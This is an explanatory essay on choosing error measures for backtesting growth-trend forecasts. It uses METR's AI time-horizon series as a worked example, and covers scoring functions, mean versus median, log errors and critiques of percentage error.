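# Error measures for backtesting trend forecasts, with AI progress as the test case

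## What a backtest of a growth trend produces

A backtest tests a forecasting method on the past. The forecaster picks a past date, forecasts what came next using only the data available up to that date, and compares the forecasts with what happened. An error measure turns those comparisons into a number, which a reader can use to rank methods or judge how far to trust a method's next forecast. The choice of measure matters because two measures applied to the same errors can rank the same two methods in opposite order.

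A backtest makes forecasts as if from a past date, called the forecast origin. The lead time is the distance from the origin to the date being forecast, and the outcome is the value observed on that date. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran a backtest on yearly costs for 53 technologies, from transistors to polyester fibre. At every year with enough earlier data, they fitted a trend to the five most recent yearly changes and forecast every later year in the series. This gave them 6,391 forecasts at lead times of up to 20 years. Moving the origin along the series in this way is called rolling-origin evaluation. Svetunkov (2025) points out in *Rolling Origin* that with a single origin, a poor model can beat a better one merely because of where an outlier or a sudden shift in level fell.

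Backtests are one of the few sources of scores for AI forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) and list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. We have to wait until 2035 to score a forecast for that year. A backtest gives scores now, but whoever designs it already knows what happened.

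### Exponential growth on a log scale

Extrapolating a trend means assuming that a past pattern will continue and reading future values off it. The AI series that forecasters extrapolate most often comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, and tracks the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs, regardless of how long the AI takes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and ran AI agents about eight times on each. For each AI model, they then fitted a curve of its chance of success against the time the task takes a person. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

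GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds. By early 2025 the best models were at about an hour or more, and the growth in between was roughly exponential, meaning that the series multiplied by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If the time horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every D days, then after d days it is

H = H₀ × 2^(d/D), and so log₂ H = log₂ H₀ + d/D.

The second form is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/D, which is why people plot such series on a log scale. Equal vertical distances on that scale are equal multiples, so 1 minute is as far from 2 as 100 is from 200. Any base of logarithm works, but base 2 is convenient because one unit is one doubling. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the log of the time horizon against release date and got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

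From there an extrapolation takes one line of arithmetic. A METR staff member's post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, starts from a model that could do tasks of about five hours and a trend of slightly less than two doublings a year, which puts the best time horizon at the end of 2026 somewhat under 20 hours. (The author was by then already finding forecasts made a month earlier much too conservative.)

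When a trend is straight on a log scale, some doublings can still be harder to achieve than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An error measure built on ratios counts the two increases as equal because both are a factor of ten.

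### Temporary noise and accumulating noise

Real data scatter around the line, and a forecast depends on what one takes the scatter to be. Write y for the log of the series, b for its growth per step and T for the last step before the forecast. The usual fitted line is

y(t) = a + b·t + e(t),

where e(t) is noise that affects one observation and then vanishes. The main alternative is the random walk with drift,

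y(t) = y(t−1) + b + n(t),

where each step adds the growth b plus a random shock n(t) that stays in the series for good. Suppose a new AI model lands one doubling above the trend. Someone who believes in the fitted line expects the next model to be back near the line. Someone who believes in the random walk moves every later forecast up by a doubling.

The regression line and the random walk also start their forecasts from different places. Nau (2014) explains in *Notes on the random walk model* that a regression line is anchored at the centre of the data and hardly moves when one more point is added, while the random walk starts from the latest observation. The random walk's simplest growth estimate uses only the first and last points. In METR's revised estimates, *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), GPT-4 (March 2023) has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025)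 has one of 60 minutes. That is 4.1 doublings in 713 days, or one per 174 days, which is faster than the 207 days from the regression line that goes back to 2019. Nau warns that this growth estimate is very sensitive to how much history is used.

The fitted line and the random walk differ more in the uncertainty of their forecasts. The lecture note *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals* derives this difference for a forecaster who knows a and b exactly. Under the fitted line, the error of a forecast h steps ahead is the noise at that date, e(T+h), so its variance is σ² whether h is 1 or 100. Under the random walk, the error is the sum of all the shocks up to that date, n(T+1) + … + n(T+h). The shocks are independent, so their variances add up to hσ², and the standard deviation grows with the square root of the lead time. A prediction interval four times as far ahead is therefore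 twice as wide. In practice nobody knows b exactly, and under either model an error in the slope adds a forecast error proportional to the lead time.

According to the same note, most economists find the constant-width band too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond also favored the random walk, which gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short lead times, though they concede that most of their series were much too short for the formal test that distinguishes the two models. METR's series of frontier models is no longer than many of theirs, so it is unlikely to settle the question either. In the simple form above, neither model allows the growth rate to change, and for AI that omission may matter most. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in METR's series became about 40% faster in October 2024, around when reasoning models, which work through a problem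 at length before answering, came into use.

Once the forecaster specifies how the noise is distributed, either model gives a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. If the noise is normal on the log scale, the distribution in the original units is lognormal. It is symmetric when measured in doublings but has a long upper tail when measured in minutes. Farmer and Lafond issued forecasts in this form, with the median as the headline number, and argued that giving a single number without a spread can be dangerous when the uncertainty is large.

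### One origin, three forecasts

The forecast origin is 24 February 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The forecast starts from that model's time horizon of 60 minutes and assumes that the horizon doubles every 207 days, so a model released d days later has a forecast of 60 × 2^(d/207) minutes. OpenAI's o3 came out after 51 days, about a quarter of a doubling, so its forecast is 71 minutes. The table adds the two other releases, with outcomes from METR's January 2026 estimates.

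| AI model | Release date | Lead time (days) | Forecast (minutes) | Outcome (minutes) | Outcome minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 51 | 71 | 121 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 164 | 104 | 214 | 110 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 273 | 150 | 320 | 170 |

This is a constructed example. Nobody could have issued these forecasts on that day, because METR first published the series in March 2025. The starting value of 60 minutes is a later re-estimate (METR's earlier figure was 56). The 207-day slope comes from a fit that already included o3, so one of the outcomes leaked into the forecasting method. The effect is small. The slope METR published before o3's release was 212 days, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), and using it would lower the last forecast from 150 minutes to about 146. The example also mixes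 the two trend models, since it takes its slope from a fitted line but starts from the latest observation, as a random walk does.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, uses a cleaner design. It fits the trend only to frontier models released before a chosen break, then compares that trend with models measured later. According to the paper, this check shows how well the earlier trend tracked later results but cannot validate the future path.

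For Claude Opus 4.5 the example also needs a predictive distribution, assumed here to be lognormal with a median of 150 minutes and a standard deviation of one doubling. It puts about 68% of the probability between 75 and 300 minutes and about 14% at or above the outcome of 320, so the outcome is high but not extreme. The spread is a round number, not a model estimate. It is much wider than uncertainty in the slope alone would suggest, because a forecast can also be wrong in other ways. With the two ends of Kwa and colleagues' interval for the doubling time, 166 and 240 days, the same formula gives 188 and 132 minutes, and the outcome is far above that range.

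All three forecasts were considerably too low. They share a starting value and a slope, so they are closer to one piece of evidence about the method than to three. The slope is the most likely cause. METR's January 2026 estimates put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. From the same 60-minute starting value, those slopes would give forecasts of about 157, 255 and 500 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This is not a fair test, because METR fitted all three slopes to data that already included the outcome, but it shows roughly how much the forecast depends on where the history starts.

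This backtest treats the outcomes as exact, although METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the choice of statistical model also shifts the estimates. The outcomes are all below 16 hours, the level above which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements with the current tasks as unreliable.

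### What goes wrong with errors in minutes

The average miss in the table, 110 minutes, is a poor summary of the errors. It is larger than the forecast for o3, and Claude Opus 4.5 alone accounts for just over half of the total error. Squaring the errors before averaging, as many standard measures do, raises that model's share to about two thirds.

The problem is worse over a longer span than it is for three models from a single year. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, METR's values rise from 3.5 minutes to 320, a factor of 91. A forecast of 35 minutes for GPT-4 would be wrong by a factor of ten, and its error would be 31.5 minutes. A forecast that missed Claude Opus 4.5 by 10% would be very accurate for this field, but its error would be 32 minutes. An average in minutes treats the two as about equally bad. Over a span like this, a score in minutes mostly reflects the errors on the last one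 or two models, so the early forecasts in a backtest with many origins barely count.

Minutes can still be the right unit. Someone who wants to know how much skilled labour an AI model could take over may give an extra hour the same weight whatever percentage of the total it is. Before choosing a measure, one has to decide which errors count as equal. Forecasts of 160 and 640 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 are each off by a factor of two, but the first misses by 160 minutes and the second by 320.

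The kind of forecast the measure scores also matters. For the same model on the same date, the example gives a single number (150 minutes), an interval (75 to 300 minutes) and a full distribution. A formula that compares one number with one outcome cannot credit a spread that reflects the actual uncertainty, or penalise one too wide to be useful.

People most often overlook how an error measure influences the number a forecaster reports. If a forecaster believes the lognormal distribution above but may report only one number, the number with the best expected score depends on the measure. Under some measures it is well away from 150. A forecaster who knows the measure in advance can therefore improve the expected score by adjusting the reported number, without changing any belief about AI.

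## What a single-number forecast is meant to report

A forecaster who believes the lognormal distribution from the running example, but may give only one number for Claude Opus 4.5, could reasonably report its mode, median or mean. The mode, or most likely value, is about 93 minutes. The median, which the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, is 150 minutes. The mean, or average outcome over many repetitions, is about 191 minutes. The three differ because the distribution has a long upper tail.

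A functional is a rule that takes a distribution and returns one number, such as its mean or median. A forecaster facing an uncertain future holds a probability distribution, if only implicitly, and gives a single-number forecast by reporting one functional of it. Under any given error measure, one particular functional has the lowest expected penalty, and which one depends on the measure. An evaluator who picks the measure without knowing which functional the forecasters reported may therefore penalise them for reporting a different functional from the one that measure rewards. Gneiting (2010) concludes in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that the evaluator must either disclose the error measure in advance or ask for a named functional and score it with a measure that fits.

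Saying that human forecasters hold a probability distribution is an idealisation, since few of them could write theirs down, but a trend model does compute one. Different error measures provably favour different functionals of a distribution.

### Which number each error measure rewards

A scoring function S(x, y) assigns a penalty to a forecast x when the outcome is y, and lower is better. Squared error, (x − y)², and absolute error, |x − y|, are familiar examples. Before the outcome Y is known, the forecaster can work out the expected penalty of each possible report. Decision theorists call the report with the lowest expected penalty the Bayes rule.

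A scoring function is consistent for a functional T if reporting T is always a best choice. For every distribution F under consideration and every alternative report x,

E[S(T(F), Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)], where Y follows F.

A scoring function that gave every forecast the same penalty would pass this test for every functional but be useless. Strict consistency rules it out by requiring that no other report does equally well. A functional is elicitable if it has at least one strictly consistent scoring function.

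Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean, provided the variance is finite. Write m for the mean and split the error into two parts, Y − x = (Y − m) + (m − x). Squaring gives

(Y − x)² = (Y − m)² + 2(Y − m)(m − x) + (m − x)².

The middle term averages to zero because Y − m does. The expected penalty is therefore the variance of Y, which the forecaster cannot change, plus (m − x)², which is zero only when x = m. In the running example, the variance is about 22,400 square minutes. Reporting 150 instead of 191 adds 41², or roughly 1,700, which raises the expected penalty by about 7%.

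Raising a forecast by a tiny amount δ brings it δ closer to every outcome above it and moves it δ farther from every outcome below it, so the expected absolute error changes by δ × (probability below − probability above). Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected error when more than half of the probability lies above it, and lowering it does so when more than half lies below. The expected error is smallest at the median. For Claude Opus 4.5, it is about 98 minutes if the forecast is 150 minutes and about 103 minutes if the forecast is 191.

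Each of these measures belongs to a larger family. The scoring functions that are consistent for the mean are, under mild smoothness conditions, exactly the Bregman functions,

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where φ is any convex function. The penalty is the height of the curve φ at the outcome above the tangent drawn at the forecast. With φ(x) = x² it is squared error. To see why the whole family rewards the mean, subtract the expected penalty of reporting m from that of reporting x. The difference is φ(m) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(m − x), which cannot be negative because a convex curve never dips below its tangent. The choice φ(x) = −log x gives y/x − log(y/x) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast. An evaluator can therefore count errors as ratios and still reward the mean.

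For a quantile, the value that the outcome falls below with probability α, the matching family is the generalised piecewise linear functions,

S(x, y) = (1[x ≥ y] − α)(g(x) − g(y)),

where g never decreases and 1[x ≥ y] equals 1 if the forecast is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. The median is the quantile with α = ½. Taking g(x) = x then gives half the absolute error, and taking g(x) = log x gives half the absolute error on the log scale, so both reward the median. (At other values of α, g(x) = x gives the pinball loss.)

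Some functionals have no strictly consistent scoring function. Suppose the report t has the lowest expected penalty under each of two distributions. The expected penalty under a mixture is a weighted average of the penalties under the two, so t must also be best under any mixture of them. The variance fails this requirement. An outcome certain to be 0 has variance 0, and so does one certain to be 10, but a coin toss between them has variance 25. The mode meets the requirement but still has no strictly consistent scoring function for broad classes of distributions. Gneiting left that question open, and Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, credit Heinrich with settling it in 2014.

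The nearest substitute for scoring the mode is a hit-or-miss score, which is 1 if the outcome is more than a fixed distance from the forecast and 0 otherwise. The best forecast under this score is the midpoint of the most probable interval that extends that distance to each side. This midpoint approaches the mode as the distance shrinks. Gneiting also discusses a version from survival analysis that counts a forecast as a hit if it is within a factor of two of the outcome. The best forecast is then the midpoint of the most probable interval on the log scale. For a lognormal belief, that is the median (150 minutes in the example) rather than the mode.

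### A simulation in which the best-informed forecaster loses

Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset value. Each day's value is the square of a normally distributed quantity with mean zero. The variance of that quantity equals 0.05 plus 0.20 times the previous day's asset value plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance. Over the long run the asset value averages 1.

The statistician knows this process and the current variance, and reports the true mean of the day's value. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Gneiting's "Mr. Bayes" knows as much as the statistician but reports whichever functional minimizes the expected error under the measure being used.

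| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error divided by outcome | Error divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Of the first three forecasters, the statistician scores best only on squared error, the one measure here that rewards forecasting the mean. The pessimist scores best on absolute error and on percentage error (error divided by outcome), and the optimist on relative error (error divided by forecast).

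The absolute-error result comes from skew. The median of a squared normal quantity is only 0.455 times its mean, so the statistician's report is more than twice the one that minimizes expected absolute error. When the variance is exactly 1, the expected absolute error is about 0.968 for the statistician's report of 1 and about 0.962 for the pessimist's report of 0.05, so the pessimist's tiny lead is not sampling luck. Mr. Bayes, who reports the median, beats both comfortably.

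Percentage error divides by the outcome, which is often close to zero, so a forecast above the outcome can have an enormous error, while a positive forecast below it always has an error under 1. Even the pessimist's 0.05 is above the outcome on some days, and those days raise its average error to 14,000. Mr. Bayes avoids such errors by forecasting 0.0000000001 every day. Relative error divides by the forecast instead, which favors high forecasts. The forecast that minimizes expected relative error here is 2.366 times the mean, and the optimist's 5 has a lower average relative error than the statistician's forecast of the mean.

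The simulation is an extreme case. The mean of the asset value is 2.2 times its median, compared with 1.27 times in the Claude Opus 4.5 example, and its outcomes cluster near zero, while time horizons do not. A mismatch between the error measure and the functional would usually matter less for a growth forecast, but it can still reverse the ranking of two methods with similar scores.

### Growth trends: the median is 150, the mean is 191

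Extrapolating a straight line on a log scale and converting the result back to minutes gives a median. Taking exponents preserves order, so a value with half the probability above it on the log scale still has half above it in minutes. The conversion does not preserve the mean. For example, 75 and 300 minutes are each one doubling away from 150, so their average on the log scale converts back to 150 minutes, but their average in minutes is 187.5.

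For a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of s doublings, the exact relation is

mean = median × 2^(0.3466 × s²).

The constant is half the natural logarithm of 2. With s = 1 the factor is 1.27, which turns a median of 150 minutes into a mean of 191. A forecaster who reports the mean therefore expects the outcome to fall below it about 64% of the time. An evaluator who mistook the mean for a median would wrongly diagnose a bias.

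The exponent contains the square of the spread, so the gap between mean and median widens quickly with lead time. Suppose the spread grows as it does in a random walk, from one doubling at 273 days to two doublings at 1,092 days. With the same 207-day doubling time, the median forecast at 1,092 days is about 39 hours and the mean is about 101 hours.

Farmer and Lafond chose to forecast the median cost mainly because, unlike the mean of a lognormal distribution, it doesn't depend on the variance, which they would have to estimate. They add that the expected cost diverges as the lead time grows, because the trend itself is uncertain. In their formulas, if the standard deviation K of one year's shock is known and the trend is estimated from m yearly changes, the variance of the log cost τ years ahead is K²(τ + τ²/m). The mean cost is the median cost multiplied by the exponential of half that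 variance. The median falls at a steady exponential rate, but the multiplier has τ² in its exponent, so the mean eventually rises.

For example, they estimate that the log cost of DRAM memory chips falls by 0.45 a year, with K = 0.38. With m = 5, as in their main backtest, the mean cost falls for about 13 years and then rises without limit, while the median keeps falling. Hardly anyone expects memory chips to become ever more expensive. The mean rises because there is a small probability that five years of data gave a badly wrong trend. These figures treat K as known. When K is also estimated, the errors on the log scale follow a Student t distribution, whose tails are heavy enough to make the mean cost infinite at every lead time, so a backtest can't score the model's mean forecasts.

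The mean is still the right target for someone who needs totals, because the mean of a total equals the sum of the means, which is generally not true of medians. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example with two independent quantities, each with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678. The mean of their total is 4. The median of their total is 3.672, but the two medians add up to only 3.356. Means are therefore the better choice for someone who forecasts AI spending company by company and then sums the forecasts, and squared error is the natural way to score them.

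### Whether forecasters must know the measure in advance

Evaluators most need to disclose the measure or name the functional when the predictive distribution is skewed. If it is symmetric with a single peak, its mean, median and mode are the same, and any scoring function that grows with the size of the error rewards reporting that value. The running example is symmetric in doublings, so much of the ambiguity disappears if both the forecast and the error are on the log scale. The ambiguity would return for a forecaster who thinks growth might suddenly accelerate, because that forecaster's distribution would be skewed even in doublings.

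The choice of measure often seems to matter little in practice. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2022), a large empirical comparison, found only small discrepancies between measures when ranking forecasting methods, especially within one type of measure, such as percentage or scaled errors. Gneiting's reversals should therefore not be expected everywhere. But the comparison concerns average ranks over many series, and a clearly better method will tend to score better under most measures. A backtest of AI trends usually has one series, a wide spread and few outcomes, so a difference of a third of a doubling between mean and median could decide the result.

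Specifying the error measure in advance matters less when backtesting statistical models. If a model outputs a full predictive distribution, the backtester can fairly choose the number to score afterward, taking the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. Similarly, Gneiting recommends that forecasting competitions let entrants submit a separate number for each measure when the measures have different target functionals. Advance notice still matters when the forecaster is a person or when only one number was published.

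Even people who are told which functional to report may not report it accurately. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite a 1964 experiment in which respondents with the right incentives could predict a mode or a median accurately but had difficulty with a mean. This is another reason to ask for medians in growth forecasts, since forecasters can judge what value is equally likely to be too high or too low without averaging over a long tail.

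### Published forecasts labelled "best guess"

Most forecasts about AI reach a backtester as a bare number. Suppose a forecaster had published "150 minutes" for Claude Opus 4.5 and privately held a lognormal belief with a spread of one doubling. If 150 was the median, the outcome of 320 minutes was 1.1 doublings above the median. If 150 was the mean, the median was about 118 minutes and the outcome was 1.4 doublings above it. If 150 was the mode, the median was about 243 minutes and the outcome was 0.4 doublings above it. The same number could therefore come from a belief that fit the outcome fairly well or from one that fit it poorly.

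With enough forecasts from the same source, a statistician can try to infer the functional. If the forecasts are medians, outcomes should land above them half the time, whatever the forecaster knew at the time. If they are means, the errors should average zero and be uncorrelated with anything the forecaster knew. Dimitriadis and colleagues extended this kind of test to the mode and applied it to nearly 4,000 answers from a New York Federal Reserve survey about people's future earnings. The answers were incompatible with rational forecasts of the mean or the median but compatible with forecasts of the mode, so people seem to have reported the income they thought most likely. For the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of US economic growth, the tests rejected the median and the mode but not the mean.

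Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, also examined the Federal Reserve's growth forecasts and found a tendency to exaggerate when extreme values seemed likely. The functional a forecaster reports may therefore change with circumstances. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that a record of forecasts and outcomes can at best identify the functional, not the scoring function the forecaster had in mind, because many scoring functions reward the same functional. If every predictive distribution is symmetric, the mean and median are equal, so the record cannot show which one the forecaster reported.

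These tests also assume that the forecaster was rational, meaning that they used the available information well. Three outcomes above their forecasts could mean that the forecaster reports modes, or that the forecaster's trend was too slow. AI forecasters each have only a few resolved cases, and their forecasts share large errors, so I doubt the tests could distinguish these two explanations.

The forecasters' own documentation is more useful. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, says that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved later, though the team still considered the scenario's timeline close to the most likely one. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median year for artificial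 general intelligence as 2027 in January 2025 and 2028 in February. A backtester who entered 2027 as the team's median would be treating a mode as a median. Where no such record exists, the backtester can at least state which functional the score assumes and show how much the result changes under another.

### Scoring on several measures

An evaluator who does not know which functional the forecasters meant to report might score every forecast on several measures. If one method wins on all of them, the ranking probably does not depend on a guess about the functional. Business forecasting guides recommend this practice, and Gneiting accepts it provided all the measures are consistent for the same functional.

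Without that condition, the measures may have no single optimal number in common. Gneiting's example is the US Census Bureau, which planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census on five measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. Different functionals minimise these two (for percentage error, it is a number below the median), so no procedure can minimise both. Averaging a method's ranks across such measures does not help, because it favours a compromise between functionals that nobody requested. Using several measures also lets an evaluator report only the one on which a favoured method won.

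Agreement between measures can also mislead. In the running example, all three outcomes were above the forecasts. Reporting means instead of medians would have improved the score on both absolute error and squared error without any change in the underlying belief. The measures agree because they are calculated from the same three outcomes, which all happened to be high.

Using only error measures that reward the median settles which number to report, but the measures can still rank two imperfect methods differently. For example, absolute error in minutes and absolute error in doublings both reward the median, but they weight short and long time horizons differently.

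## Log errors for series that grow exponentially

The log error of a forecast is the logarithm of the outcome divided by the forecast. In base 2 it comes out in doublings:

log error = log₂(outcome / forecast) = log₂(outcome) − log₂(forecast).

A perfect forecast has a log error of 0. The error is +1 if the outcome was twice the forecast and −1 if it was half the forecast. The second form of the equation is the ordinary error, outcome minus forecast, with both on the log scale. Kwa and colleagues fitted their trend by least squares on that scale, so log errors evaluate its forecasts on the same scale used to fit it.

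### Units, direction and addition

Changing units doesn't affect the log error, because it multiplies the outcome A and the forecast F by the same constant c, and log₂(cA / cF) = log₂(A / F). The forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 is off by 1.09 doublings in either minutes or hours.

The same cancellation removes some measurement errors. Kwa and colleagues explain that errors in their time horizons are highly correlated between models, because a sample of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's estimate. If it raises them all by the same factor, the forecast's starting value and the outcome rise together and the log error stays the same. The errors cancel only if both values come from the same edition of the data. METR's January 2026 revision raised the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 56 to 60 minutes and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours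 20 (*METR have released time horizons 1.1*). The error for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 1.05 doublings with the old values and 1.09 with the new ones, but 1.2 with the old starting value and the new outcome.

Swapping the forecast F and the outcome A changes only the sign of the log error, since log₂(F / A) = −log₂(A / F). Forecasts of 160 and 640 minutes for an outcome of 320 therefore have errors of −1 and +1. As percentages of the outcome, the same errors are 50% and 100%.

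Log errors also add up over successive periods. Suppose the series grows by a factor a₁ and then a₂, while the forecast, from the same starting value, grows by f₁ and then f₂. The final error is

log₂(a₁a₂ / f₁f₂) = log₂(a₁/f₁) + log₂(a₂/f₂).

In the running example, the forecast fell behind the outcome by 0.77 doublings in the 51 days before o3, another 0.27 in the 113 days before GPT-5 and another 0.05 in the last 109 days, for a total of 1.09 doublings. Percentages don't add in this way. The outcome rose 70%, 21% and 4% relative to the forecast in the three periods, which sums to 95%, but it ended 113% above the forecast.

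### Doublings, natural logs and factors

Published log errors come in different bases. Multiplying an error in doublings (base 2) by 0.693 converts it to natural logs, and multiplying it by 0.301 converts it to base 10. Raising 2 to the error in doublings gives the factor by which the forecast missed.

| Doublings | Natural log | Base-10 log | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1.1 |
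| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 4 |
| 3.32 | 2.30 | 1 | 10 |

Farmer and Lafond use natural logs, so their yearly shock of 0.38 for DRAM chips equals 0.55 doublings. Small errors in natural logs are close to percentage errors, so a 10% miss is 0.095. This doesn't hold for large errors. A miss by a factor of two is 0.69, but the forecast is either 100% too high or 50% too low.

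A worse mistake is to compute a percentage error on the logs, because the result depends on the unit. In minutes, the log₂ of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is 8.32 and the forecast's is 7.23, an error of 13%. In hours, the two logs are 2.42 and 1.32, an error of 45%. Morley, Brito and Welling (2018), in *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio*, identify this mistake in several published tests of models of the Earth's radiation belts, where it made the errors look far too small.

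### The running example in doublings

The forecasts for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have log errors of 0.77, 1.04 and 1.09 doublings. The mean is 0.97 doublings, so the forecasts typically missed by a factor of 2^0.97, or 1.96. Measuring error in doublings instead of minutes lowers Claude Opus 4.5's share of the total error from just over half to 38% and raises o3's from 15% to 26%.

A backtester can average the errors with or without their signs. In the running example, the signed mean and the mean absolute error are both 0.97, because every outcome was above its forecast. Errors of +0.77, −1.04 and +1.09 would have the same mean absolute error but a signed mean of only 0.27. A signed mean of 0.97 points to bias, meaning a tendency to miss in one direction, though the three errors are not independent evidence.

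The next table recomputes the errors with METR's two faster doubling times, which again have the advantage of hindsight.

| Assumed doubling time | o3 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Signed mean | Mean absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 0.77 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 131 days | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 89 days | 0.44 | −0.01 | −0.65 | −0.07 | 0.37 |

The 89-day slope's forecasts are too low at first and then too high, so its signed mean error is close to zero. That number alone would make the forecasts look nearly perfect. A backtest should report both the signed and absolute means and, with so few forecasts, list each error.

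### Which average to report

The mean absolute log error is the easiest summary to explain because, with base-2 logs, raising 2 to its value gives a typical factor by which the forecasts missed. Forecasters minimize their expected error on this measure by reporting the median of their predictive distribution.

The root mean squared log error is the square root of the average squared log error. Forecasters minimize their expected squared error by reporting the mean, so they minimize their expected squared log error by reporting the mean of the logs, which is the geometric mean when converted back to minutes. For a lognormal distribution the geometric mean equals the median, so the forecaster in the running example would report 150 minutes under either summary. The two differ if a forecaster gives 150 minutes an 80% chance and 600 minutes, after a sudden acceleration, a 20% chance. The median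 is then 150 minutes, the geometric mean is 198 and the ordinary mean is 240.

Squaring also lets a backtester separate bias from scatter, because the mean squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors. In the running example, the root mean squared log error is 0.98, the bias is 0.97 and the standard deviation of the errors is 0.14, so almost all of the squared error comes from bias. For an unbiased method with normally distributed log errors, the root mean squared log error estimates the standard deviation of the noise, which a forecaster can use to set the width of the next forecast. The 0.98 here is close to the spread of one doubling assumed earlier for Claude Opus 4.5, but it doesn't support that assumption because the errors are all on one side.

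A third summary takes the median of the absolute log errors. Morley and colleagues convert it to a percentage and name it the median symmetric accuracy:

100 × (2^(median of |log error|) − 1).

In the running example, the median error is 1.04 doublings, a factor of 2.06, so the median symmetric accuracy is 106%. This means that half of the forecasts differ from the outcome by less than 106% of the smaller of the two values. Despite the measure's name, lower values are better.

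The median absolute log error doesn't depend on how large the worst misses are. If Claude Opus 4.5's true time horizon were 729 minutes, the top of METR's interval, the median error would stay at 1.04, while the mean absolute log error would rise to 1.36 and the root mean squared log error to 1.51. The median error is not an average of penalties, so the earlier theory of consistent scoring functions doesn't cover it. A forecaster who wants to minimise it should work on the log scale and report the midpoint of the narrowest range that holds half the probability. If the forecaster's belief is lognormal, this midpoint is again the median of that belief.

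### What comparisons with percentage errors found

The main published case for log errors comes from criticism of the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which averages the absolute error divided by the outcome. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation*, argued for replacing MAPE with a measure based on the log of the accuracy ratio (the forecast divided by the outcome). This log is the log error with the sign reversed, so a positive value means the forecast was too high.

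Tofallis simulated data in which the noise multiplies the true value, so the scatter grows with the level, and used each measure to choose between prediction models. The log ratio was far better at picking the right model than MAPE, which systematically favoured models whose predictions were too low. He also proved that a least-squares regression on the log ratio predicts the geometric mean, whereas a model fitted to minimise MAPE predicts no simple statistic. The simulated noise suits the log ratio, so the simulation result doesn't carry over to data whose scatter is the same size at every level. Time horizons are much more like his simulated data, since their scatter is roughly even on a log scale.

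The flow of electrons in the radiation belts varies by orders of magnitude along a single satellite orbit. Morley and colleagues therefore wanted an error measure that treats a miss by a given factor equally in both directions, resists outliers and is easy to interpret. In their first test, they built a series spanning about five orders of magnitude and made three sets of forecasts, each wrong by exactly a factor of two. One set was always too high, one was always too low and one was a random mix. The median symmetric accuracy was 100% for all three. MAPE was 100% for the high forecasts, 50% for the low ones and 74.3% for the mix.

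The next test added random noise to the series on the log scale, with errors spread evenly around a point near zero. The forecasts were 5% too high when measured by the average signed percentage error, but 1.1% too low when measured by a bias measure based on the median log ratio. The apparent overprediction arises because a forecast of twice the actual value counts as a +100% error, while a forecast of half the actual value counts as −50%.

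For real daily forecasts of electron exposure at the altitude of communications satellites, MAPE was about 263,000% because one forecast was far too high. Removing that day reduced MAPE to 276% but changed the median symmetric accuracy only from 180.4% to 177.7%, so a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 2.8 with or without it. After the removal, the average percentage error still indicated overestimation, at +210.5%, while the median error was an underestimate of 15.4%.

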